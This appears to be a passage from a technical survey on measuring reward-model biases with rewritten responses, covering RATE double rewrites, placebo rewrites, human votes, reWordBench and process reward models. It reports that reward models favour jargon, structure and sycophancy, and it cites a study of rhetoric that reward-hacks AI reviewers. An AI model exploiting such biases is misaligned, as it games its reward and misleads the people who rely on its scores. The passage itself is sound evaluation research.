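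With the authors swapped, a person wrote the chosen response, which scores 1.5, and a language model wrote the rejected one, which scores 2.0, so the reward model ranks the original pair incorrectly. After rewriting, the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one stays at 2.0. The ranking is now correct, and the paraphrases appear to have improved the reward model.

The drop in ranking accuracy therefore depends on who wrote the seed pairs. In a suite with 70 pairs of the first kind and 30 of the second, accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, a drop of 40 points. With 50 of each kind, the same reward model has an accuracy of 50% before and after, so the drop is zero even though every ranking has flipped.

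Using seed pairs in which one author wrote both responses reduces the problem. For their questions on following precise instructions, Malik and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from one language model to keep the general quality similar. Even then, a rejected response often has more flaws for the generator to repair, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing step. If the generator repairs them, $G_r$ is larger than $G_c$, the chosen response's lead shrinks, and the reward model looks more fragile than it is.

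### When the generator, reward model and checker are related

Using a generator from the same model family as the reward model can add to these errors. Suppose two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, both deduct 0.8 points for a factual error, and a Llama model writes the degraded answers. If its style earns a bonus of 0.5 from the Llama-based reward model and 0.1 from the Qwen-based one, the measured changes are −0.3 and −0.7. The tester would wrongly conclude that the Llama-based model is less sensitive to errors. These numbers are also invented, and the bias that Malik and colleagues measured was slight, so the real distortion may be smaller.

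A checker from the same model family as the generator is probably the greater risk, because it can miss the generator's errors, and a reward model from that family may miss them too. If a paraphrase introduces a misconception common to the family, the checker approves the case and the related reward model passes, while a reward model from another family may fail the test because it detects the mistake.

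Existing suites vary in how well they avoid the overlap. Wu and colleagues used a Llama model to write their paraphrases, and seven of the ten reward models in their format-swap test have Llama in their names. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 write the cases and GPT-5.2 check them, which at least separates writing from checking.

Choosing a generator from a different model family than the reward model's base doesn't guarantee independence, because reward models also pick up preferences from their training data. The Tulu preference data contains about 270,000 comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the better response. A reward model trained on it may have a Llama base and still have learned GPT-4o's preferences, so rewrites by GPT-4o are not a neutral test of it. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models also respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they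 couldn't check because their measure requires token probabilities, which they didn't have for those models.

There is also an argument for using a generator related to the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy with several reward models and averaged its results over nine benchmarks, where it started at 54.1. Tulu-based reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench 2 and were trained on prompts similar to the policy's raised this average to about 60. Llama-based ones scored higher on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. A developer who follows this evidence will pair a reward model with a policy from the same lineage, so the reward model will be scoring text in that family's style. Rewrites by a related generator are more realistic for such a reward model, even though they make it harder to say what caused a change in score.

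### The artefacts that templates leave

A template transformation also has off-target effects, and the same equation applies. But with a template, the tester can see what went into $G$.

Fein and colleagues used a fixed template to test how reward models treat uncertainty. One version of an answer begins "The answer is", and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged, its win rate against an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. The seven added words must have caused that drop. They express doubt, which is what the test targets, but they also make the sentence longer and more conversational. A tester could check whether length matters by adding seven neutral words instead and comparing the results.

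Every templated case contains the same seven-word hedging sentence, so a larger suite can't show whether the reward model marks down hedging in general or this sentence in particular. Generator style also repeats from case to case, which creates the same problem. It's easy to write five more hedging sentences, but a generator's habits are hard to list, let alone vary one at a time.

Template artefacts also tend to look unlike chat model output. A row of quotation marks may lower a score just because the text is strange. A policy is unlikely to produce much text like that, so the result can be a poor guide to how the reward model behaves in training. A generator's artefacts, by contrast, look like ordinary chatbot prose, so they are easy to miss and similar to the text that a policy produces.

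Rule-based changes can also affect two responses unequally when their authors write differently. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus for clean prose, and a rule adds typos to both a polished model-written answer and a human answer that was already full of typos. The model-written answer's score will drop more, and the ranking may flip for the same reason as in the invented example. With typos, however, the tester can count the errors in each response before and after the change and leave out the pairs that started out unequal.

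## Rewriting twice and other controls for generator style

Nobody has a full list of a language model's writing habits, so a tester can't check for each one the way they can count typos before and after a change. RATE, developed by Reber and colleagues, doesn't need such a list. The generator rewrites a response to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change that attribute back. The tester compares the two rewrites, not the original. Any change the generator makes to every text should then affect both rewrites and cancel out.

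### The effect that RATE estimates

Take an attribute $W$ that a response either has ($W = 1$) or lacks ($W = 0$), such as positive sentiment. Let $Y(1)$ be a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same response without it, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big]$$

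$X$ is the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and responses. The name comes from causal inference, where the standard example is a drug trial in which each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. A dataset likewise contains only one version of each response, so the tester has to estimate the other version.

The easiest way to estimate an attribute's effect is to take the average score of the responses that have it and subtract the average score of those that don't. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. It needs no rewriting, but if the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, it includes the effect of the typos in the effect of sentiment. A larger dataset with the same pattern doesn't correct this error.

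An attribute's effect can also differ between responses that already have it and those that lack it. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers the first group, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the second. The ATU is probably the better guide to what a policy would gain by adopting the attribute, because it measures what happens when responses acquire it.

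### One rewrite and two

Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the generator's rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. The single-rewrite method compares each original with its rewrite. RATE compares the rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite. (The formulas leave out the prompt, which is the same throughout.)

| Original | Single rewrite | Double rewrite (RATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute ($W=1$) | $r(y) - r(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y,0))$ |
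| Lacks the attribute ($W=0$) | $r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(y)$ | $r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

The version with the attribute always comes first, so a positive number means that the reward model favours the attribute. Averaging the double-rewrite differences in the top row gives the ATT, and averaging those in the bottom row gives the ATU. RATE then weights the two by the sizes of the groups, $n_1$ and $n_0$:

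$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0 + n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

Reber and colleagues show how this works with a deliberately trivial attribute, whether a film review starts with a vowel. GPT-4o was told to make a typo-filled review start with a consonant instead of a vowel and to change nothing else. It changed the opening but also corrected the typos.

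| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the reward model seems to penalize opening vowels. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The first and last versions both start with a vowel, so the 2.0-point difference between their scores, which neither method reports, comes from everything else that GPT-4o changed.

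A second review starts with a consonant and has no typos. Its three scores are −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, which give an estimated effect of 0 with the single rewrite and −0.1 with the double rewrite. If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the single-rewrite ATE would be −1.0 and RATE's would be −0.05.

The error in the single-rewrite method depends on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the attribute adds $T$ points to a text's score and the generator's other changes add $G$ to every text it rewrites. If the original lacks the attribute, its score is subtracted from the rewrite's, and the estimated effect is $T + G$. If the original has the attribute, the rewrite's score is subtracted instead, and the estimate is $T - G$. In a balanced dataset the two errors cancel in the ATE. They don't cancel if only one group has typos to correct, as in the vowel example, or if the tester rewrites in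 only one direction, as most perturbation suites do.

### Experiments with a known answer

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. They varied the share of misspelt words and scored the reviews with a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. A review's first letter should have about zero effect on its score, regardless of the number of typos. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero. The test favours RATE because GPT-4o almost always corrects typos on the first rewrite, leaving nothing for the second to correct.

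The second experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, and length as the attribute. Length alone doesn't make a review more positive, so the effect should again be close to zero. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed a great deal. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward and RATE's did not. The first rewrite produced most of the improvement, and the second added a little.

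A third experiment used 5,148 responses to measure how helpfulness affects the scores of the reward model ArmoRM. Nobody knows the true effect, but it shouldn't change when helpfulness and complexity are more strongly correlated in the sample. The naive estimate rose as the correlation strengthened, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with RATE's varying less.

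On several high-ranking reward models, the naive method reported much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to fix biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it improved on length less than it first appears, and it may penalise complexity.

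Newer reward models still appear to have a length bias by naive measures. Fein and colleagues found rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for the Allen AI model they tested and 0.27 for Skywork Llama-8B across the responses in RewardBench 2. But both correlations were close to zero among ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. This gap could arise if some kinds of prompt get both longer answers and higher scores, which a naive correlation can't rule out.

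Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for all three versions. Averaging them gives these estimates for length:

| | 4 short originals | 4 long originals | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to prove anything, but they show how the effect can shrink. One short original begins "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", with no capital letter. GPT-4o's longer version is tidier and scores 0.155, compared with 0.117 for the original. The text stays tidier when it is shortened again and scores 0.147, so most of the gain had little to do with length.

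For the long originals, the explanation may be different. Shortening an answer can remove real information, and lengthening it again may only add padding. RATE then compares a short text with a padded one, and the lost information doesn't affect the result because both versions lack it. This is correct if the tester wants the effect of length alone. People who complain that reward models favour long answers may mean a broader effect, which includes the effect of the details that usually make an answer long.

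### Two assumptions and how they fail

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, other attributes $Z$ that a rewrite never touches (such as the topic), and off-target attributes $\xi$ that it may change (such as grammar). The first assumption is that the new value of $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whichever way the generator is changing $W$. The second is that the score is a sum:

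$$r = r_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + r_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

The proof is short. Take an original with the attribute, let $\xi'$ be the off-target attributes after the first rewrite, and let $\xi''$ be those after the second. RATE's difference is

$$\big[r_{W,Z}(x, 1, Z) + r_\xi(x, \xi'')\big] - \big[r_{W,Z}(x, 0, Z) + r_\xi(x, \xi')\big]$$

By the first assumption, the two $r_\xi$ terms have the same average, so they cancel and leave the effect of $W$. If the scores are also bounded and the texts are drawn independently from one population, the estimate has no systematic error and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so four times as many texts halve it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate, which isn't obvious.

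The first assumption would fail if a generator added headings whenever it lengthened a text and deleted them whenever it shortened one. A reward model that gives 0.4 points for headings and nothing for length would then score every long version 0.4 higher, and RATE would estimate a length effect of 0.4. Further rewriting wouldn't help, because the headings would still change with the length.

In one of the printed sentiment examples, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide, and GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable". The score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. Comparing the negative version with the original gives an effect of 0.068, and comparing it with the double rewrite gives 0.070. But the negative version is also false, and a good reward model should score it lower for that. The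 falsehood appeared and disappeared with the sentiment, so RATE attributed the whole drop to sentiment.

The first assumption also requires that a second pass change the text no more than a first pass would. Suppose the generator's polish raises the score by 0.3 points after one pass and by a total of 0.4 after two. Originals without the attribute then give an estimate of $T - 0.1$, and originals with it give $T + 0.1$. These errors cancel in a balanced ATE but remain in the ATT and the ATU.

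*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that second passes matter. When Opus 4.8 improved the rhetoric of scientific papers once, language model reviewers' overall rating rose by about 0.38 points, and a second pass brought the total gain to roughly 0.5. The comparison is only suggestive because both passes changed the text in the same direction, whereas RATE's second pass reverses the first.

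The second assumption fails when the attribute and the generator's style interact. In this invented example, a reward model gives extra points for length only if the prose is polished:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy human text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The same text in the generator's style | 1.5 | 2.1 | +0.6 |

Both of RATE's versions are in the generator's style, so it gives an effect of +0.6. That is correct for text in that style but wrong for the human answers the tester started with. Applying the result to human answers requires additivity, which RATE's comparison can't check because neither version is human text. For a reward model that will only score a chatbot's output, the effect in the generator's style may be more useful anyway.

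If a script can change an attribute, a tester could check additivity by having the script make the same edit to the originals and to their rewrites. If the score changes by different amounts in the two groups, results for model-styled text don't carry over to the originals.

RATE adds little to the cost of a test. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite.

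### Asking people about the same pairs

Even a perfect estimate of $T$ doesn't show that a reward model is wrong. If a longer answer explains more, it deserves a higher score. To call the effect a bias, a tester needs to know which texts people prefer, ideally from the same pairs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, combined RATE with human votes. They tested five attributes of chatbot prose: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, scored each pair of rewrites, and three people voted on it.

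The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score. The human skew rate is the share in which most voters prefer that version.

| Attribute | Skew rate, average of the reward models | Human skew rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
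| Sycophancy | Below the human rate | About 50% |

The human votes show that the reward models were biased toward jargon but had little bias toward structure. People chose the jargon version only a fifth of the time, while the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time. People liked the structured answers about as much as the reward models did. Without the human votes, a tester would probably conclude that structure was the worst bias and that jargon wasn't one at all. The three language-model judges in the same study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

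Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. It averaged 39.4% across attributes: 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. These rates depend partly on how skewed the preferences are. If two judges each choose the structured answer at random 89.5% of the time, they disagree on only 19% of pairs. For jargon, random choices at the observed rates would produce 48.5% disagreement, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

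The individual votes are also noisy, which adds to miscalibration. The published agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%, and three people voting at random would average 75%. The rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The overall human preference for shorter answers is still clear because it is based on 89 pairs, but the label on any single pair could easily have been reversed. For length, the 26-point gap between the skew rates is therefore better evidence than the miscalibration rate.

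Some of the pairs may also break RATE's first assumption. GPT-4o was instructed to add jargon by writing for a technically proficient audience, and to remove it by using language that a non-expert could easily understand. The plain version is therefore likely to be clearer as well as less technical, and people may have been voting for clarity. In every pair, the plain version has also gone through one more rewrite than the exaggerated one. For structure, the instruction printed for the second rewrite is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, but if GPT-4o received it, those pairs don't test structure properly.

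Three of the paper's authors voted on vagueness, because most of those questions concerned research on language processing and needed expert knowledge. Their agreement rate was 85.7%, higher than that of the paid voters, and they also knew what the study was looking for.

Later work suggests that training reward models out of a preference that people share can make the models disagree with people more. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on new pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected one. Skew fell for all five attributes. Disagreement with people fell for jargon and vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases are within the margin of error, but they are what we would expect if the reward models had been about right, or already too strict, before the training. *Reward Bias Substitution*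 (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of suppressing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, leaves open whether human preference is independent of length.

A cheaper way to use human readers is to have them check that a rewrite doesn't change an answer's quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does this for rewrites that change an answer's length, tone or appeals to authority. The readers found no measurable change in quality, so the paper treats any shift in a judge's score as bias. That inference depends on having enough readers, since a small group could miss a real difference.

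Human votes cost far more than rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid voters $1 per submission, so three votes on each of 100 pairs come to about $300 for one attribute. The 200 rewrites in those pairs would cost perhaps a dollar. A tester with a small budget could estimate a reward model's skew on thousands of pairs and buy votes on a random 100 of them.

### Rewriting in both directions from the same original

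RATE is one of several designs that compare model-written texts with each other. In another, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 conference submissions in opposite directions, for example with more assertive claims and with more cautious ones. Both versions came straight from the original, so each was rewritten only once. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the effect of any changes the rewriter makes in both directions.

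In their tests, GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed them under the standard instructions. On average, the six "positive" changes lowered the rating by about 0.19 points and the six "negative" changes lowered it by 0.36. A tester who ran only one set would conclude that Sonnet 5 rates assertive writing lower (from the positive versions) or cautious writing lower (from the negative ones). Comparing the two sets shows that Sonnet 5 rates the positive versions about 0.17 points higher than the negative ones, with a general penalty for having been rewritten.

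But the two rewrites may not be equally strong. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of 504 papers. The originals contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words. The confident versions contained 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of adding hedges. On an automatic check of factual consistency with the original, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895. Deleting the hedges and the emphatic words raised the hesitant versions' score to 0.935, which still leaves a gap. The hesitant versions may therefore have changed the content more, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that difference.

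Both studies tested language models that write reviews. The method needs only a number from the scorer, so it should work for reward models too, but these experiments don't show how large the correction would be.

### Placebo rewrites

In a placebo rewrite, the generator processes the text as usual but has no attribute to change. The instruction might be to write the text out again with the same content, tone and length. The placebo's score minus the original's score estimates $G$, and the tester can subtract that from the effect of the real rewrite:

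$$\big[r(\text{rewrite}) - r(\text{original})\big] - \big[r(\text{placebo}) - r(\text{original})\big] = r(\text{rewrite}) - r(\text{placebo})$$

The original drops out of the comparison, which is again between two texts from the same generator. One placebo can be reused for many attributes, so testing five attributes on a text takes six rewrites with a placebo and ten with RATE.

The placebo can miss a style effect because a generator with nothing to change may copy the text word for word, even if it would polish the text when making a real change. RATE avoids this because both of its passes involve a real change. It also provides something close to a placebo without extra rewriting, since the original and the rewrite of the rewrite have the same value of the attribute. Reber and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for these two groups in a dataset of chatbot conversations and found that the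 distribution had shifted, which is direct evidence of off-target changes.

A purpose-built placebo is a reasonable proposal for reward models, but none of these studies tests one. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studies whether rewriting hides an author's native language, includes a light proofreading prompt but averages its results with those of two stronger prompts, so its separate effect isn't reported.

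### Several generators

A result that appears with generators from different model families is less likely to come from the habits of any one family. Li and colleagues provide the clearest test. With the standard review instructions, emphasising the evidence in a paper raised ratings by 0.08 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and by 0.32 when Opus 4.8 did. Playing the evidence down lowered them by 0.22 and 0.31 respectively. The effect has the same direction with both rewriters, but the total difference is 0.30 with GPT-5.5 and 0.63 with Opus 4.8. A tester who used only one generator would have reported one of these figures as a property of the reviewers.

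The evidence for reward models is weaker. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a bias toward triple spaces, which raised the score by similar amounts whichever language model added them. This is reassuring, but a language model has little room to introduce its own style when it only adds spaces. Both RATE and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used only GPT-4o.

Using several generators can't control for habits that all chatbots share. If every generator corrects typos, a single-rewrite test will show the same false effect with all of them, and the agreement will make the effect look more convincing, so it makes sense to combine several generators with RATE or with opposing rewrites. Reporting the result for each generator separately also shows how much it depends on which generator is used.

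*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* applies a related rule to its classifiers, that no model should score text it rewrote. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) does not follow this rule. It pairs each original answer with a version rewritten once to find out which superficial features sway a panel of language-model judges, and one of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the rewrites. Generator style does less harm there than in a test of one attribute, because the aim is to reduce the influence of superficial features in general. But if a rewrite damages an answer, the method will treat the judges' correct reaction as a bias and suppress it.

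### Matching on length or format

A tester can also hold a known off-target attribute fixed by comparing only texts that match on it. *BiasScope* (2026) tried this with language-model judges. Rewrites aimed at length raised the judges' error rate by an average of 32.3%. Truncating the texts to similar lengths brought the error rate to 2.5% below its original level. For rewrites that introduced several biases at once, the error rate after truncation was still 2.2% above the original level, so length didn't explain all of their effect.

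Truncation is a crude form of matching, since it can cut off a conclusion or whatever flaw the longer text contained. Keeping only pairs that already have similar lengths avoids this but discards data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual. Matching is also limited to attributes that the tester has thought of and can measure. A generator's stock phrases and smooth transitions are harder to match than word counts and headings.

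Some of those habits can be tested separately. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) inserts words that language models overuse into existing claims to see whether vocabulary alone changes a fact-checking system's verdict. This doesn't require a generator to rewrite the whole claim, so the rest of the sentence can stay the same. The same edit would work for a reward model, and the change in score would show how much of $G$ comes from those words.

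## What templated and model-written tests show about the same reward models

reWordBench applies fixed rules and model-written paraphrases to the same reward models, so its results come closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which output a score, and three were generative. The version that Wu and colleagues published at a conference later in 2025 adds GPT-4o.

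### Falls in every category

Accuracy fell in all three of the benchmark's categories (controlled templates, naturalistic changes, and changes for one domain such as code), but by very different amounts. Adding quotation marks or spacing out the punctuation lowered each model's accuracy by at most 2 points. Labelling the good program "bad" and the bad one "good" lowered accuracy by 35 to 86 points, with one model falling from 96% to 10% on Python. A jailbreak frame lowered Self-taught-evaluator-70B's accuracy from 91% to 8% but slightly raised Skywork-Critic-8B's. Large and generative models were about as brittle as small classifiers.

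Some of the rises in accuracy are as worrying as the falls. When a rule added comments labelling both programs "bad", QRM's accuracy went from 70% to 91%. The comments give no information about which program is better, so QRM can't have become a better judge of code. At least a fifth of its rankings must have changed, but by the ranking accuracy drop, this is an improvement.

The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original data no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may rank reward models wrongly as well as overstate their accuracy. That may be true, but three of the seven classifiers were tied at 92% on the full set of original pairs, so a small change could reorder them.

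### Paraphrases against rules

Wu and colleagues ran the paraphrases and the character-noise rules on the same kinds of pairs, leaving out mathematics and code. These are the ranking accuracy drops for six of the ten models, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Paraphrase | Keyboard typos | One word deleted | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
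| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 11 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 10 | −6 | −1 | 20 |
| InternLM2-20B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 15 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 10 | 2 | 1 | 32 |

Paraphrases did more damage than keyboard typos to five of the six models, but less than look-alike letters to all six. So whether rule-based or model-written tests look tougher depends on which rule we pick.

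Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model and compared its drop under paraphrase with its drop under all the other transformations combined. RewardBench has four parts: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations where the responses differ subtly), Safety, and Reasoning (code and mathematics).

| Part of RewardBench | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under all other transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 |
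| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The second column averages very different transformations, so this is weak evidence that templates find more faults. For Chat, it covers 18 of them, from spaced punctuation to ciphers, two of which (the round trips through translation and speech) use neural networks. Leaving out the ciphers would probably lower the average a lot, and leaving out the quotation marks would raise it. The Reasoning figure includes the misleading comments, designed to contradict the right answer.

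The tests also differ in severity. The paraphraser had instructions to keep the meaning and style, whereas a cipher makes the prompt unreadable to most people. A bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because invalid cases also add to it.

Two of the paraphrase figures are odd. The benchmark's list of transformations excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing, but Reasoning consists of both, so it is unclear which pairs produced the 4.9. Safety is the only part where paraphrases did more damage than everything else, possibly because Llama, which wrote the paraphrases, softened some harmful requests or refused to reword them. In those cases, a refusal might no longer be the better response. Reading a sample of the paraphrased pairs would show whether this happened.

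### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give a script and a language model the same recipe and the same seed pairs, have them change the same responses, and score the results with the same reward models. The recipe would have to be one that both can carry out, such as removing Markdown or putting a typo in every tenth word. If both make the requested change, the target effect $T$ cancels and only the off-target effects $G$ remain:

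$$r(y_{\text{model}}) - r(y_{\text{rule}}) = (T + G_{\text{model}}) - (T + G_{\text{rule}}) = G_{\text{model}} - G_{\text{rule}}$$

A clean script has a $G$ close to zero, so the comparison would measure the generator's style almost directly.

Matching templated and model-written tests by severity is harder when only one method can make a given change. The share of words changed is a poor measure of severity, because a paraphrase can replace most words and still read well, while typos in most words would make a text tiring to read. A tester could ask people to rate how much worse each changed text is, then compare templated and model-written changes with similar ratings. The tester would still need the usual validity checks and several generators.

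No published study seems to have compared templated and model-written tests on the same reward models with the seeds, recipe and severity all matched. The comparison of SANE with JRH was about who thinks of the recipes, not what writes the text. reWordBench runs both kinds of test on the same reward models and uses the same seeds for the naturalistic changes, but it does not match the recipe or the severity.

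### Training on paraphrases helps with rules

If paraphrases and rules found unrelated weaknesses, fixing one kind would do little for the other. Wu and colleagues tested this by training reward models to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains open-ended conversations with human scores rather than preference pairs. For a response $y$ with human score $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimises the average of

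$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the score toward the human score. The second penalises any gap between the two versions' scores, with a weight $\alpha$ of 10.

They compared this regularised model with a simpler baseline, data augmentation, which treats each paraphrase as another training example with the same human score:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde{y}) - s\big)^2$$

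The regularised objective directly penalises a reward model for scoring an original and its paraphrase differently, while data augmentation does not. Suppose the human score is 3. One reward model gives both the original and the paraphrase 2.5, and another gives the original 2.5 and the paraphrase 3.5. Data augmentation assigns both models a loss of 0.5. The regularised objective assigns the consistent model 0.25 and the inconsistent one 10.25.

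| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop under other transformations, standard training | 15.9 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 21.9 |
| The same, data augmentation | 12.7 | 13.3 | 7.4 | 19.3 |
| The same, regularised | 8.3 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Accuracy on original pairs, standard → regularised | 93.6% → 90.5% | 70.6% → 66.4% | 84.6% → 78.9% | 86.6% → 84.9% |
| Accuracy on transformed pairs, standard → regularised | 78.3% → 82.6% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

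Regularised training cut the drop in accuracy under the other transformations by 48% in Chat and Chat Hard, 36% in Safety and 24% in Reasoning. The effect was especially clear when the chosen response was pasted above the prompt. Without the penalty, this frame cut accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With $\alpha$ at 20, accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 72.0%. The training paraphrases changed only responses, while this frame changes only the prompt, so the model can't have learned to handle it from similar examples.

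The regularised model's accuracy drops less partly because it starts lower. In Chat Hard, slightly more than half of the improvement comes from the model doing worse on the original pairs. In Safety, it did worse both before and after transformation, so the smaller drop isn't a gain. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed pairs is the better guide to quality, since reward models may have overfitted to the original ones. By that standard, the training helped in three of the four parts. They suggest that it didn't help in Safety because HelpSteer2 contains no examples aimed at safety.

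Surprisingly, the training did little to reduce the paraphrase drop in two parts of the benchmark. The drop went from 6.6 to 6.4 points in Chat Hard and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning. In Chat Hard, some paraphrases may have erased the subtle difference between the two responses, and training would not help a reward model rank those pairs. Where the drop did shrink, as in Chat (5.0 to 1.4), familiarity may be part of the reason, because the same Llama model wrote the training and test paraphrases from the same instruction. That explanation doesn't apply to the typos and pasted text, which rules produced, so they are a more independent test of whether the training worked.

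Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt, and also to pick responses for further training of a language model. Two language models judged the results, and they rated the response obtained with the regularised reward model as better in up to 59% of comparisons. One judge was the Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so the second, Qwen2.5-72B, provides a useful check. When Wu and colleagues compared only responses within three tokens of each other in length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52% with the Llama judge, and 50%, 54% and 47% with the Qwen judge. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, which gives standard errors of about 3 to 5 points, so the Qwen results are consistent with no advantage once length is matched.

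### Reworded and corrupted reasoning

Process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning, seem to have almost the opposite weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change to mathematical solutions or the questions they answer. Four should leave the score unchanged, and the other four should lower it. A 2025 abstract with the same title describes an earlier version of the project, called PRMProbe, and reports the same pattern. The table gives the average change in score for two 7-billion-parameter models, which score from 0 to 1.

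| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with another question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
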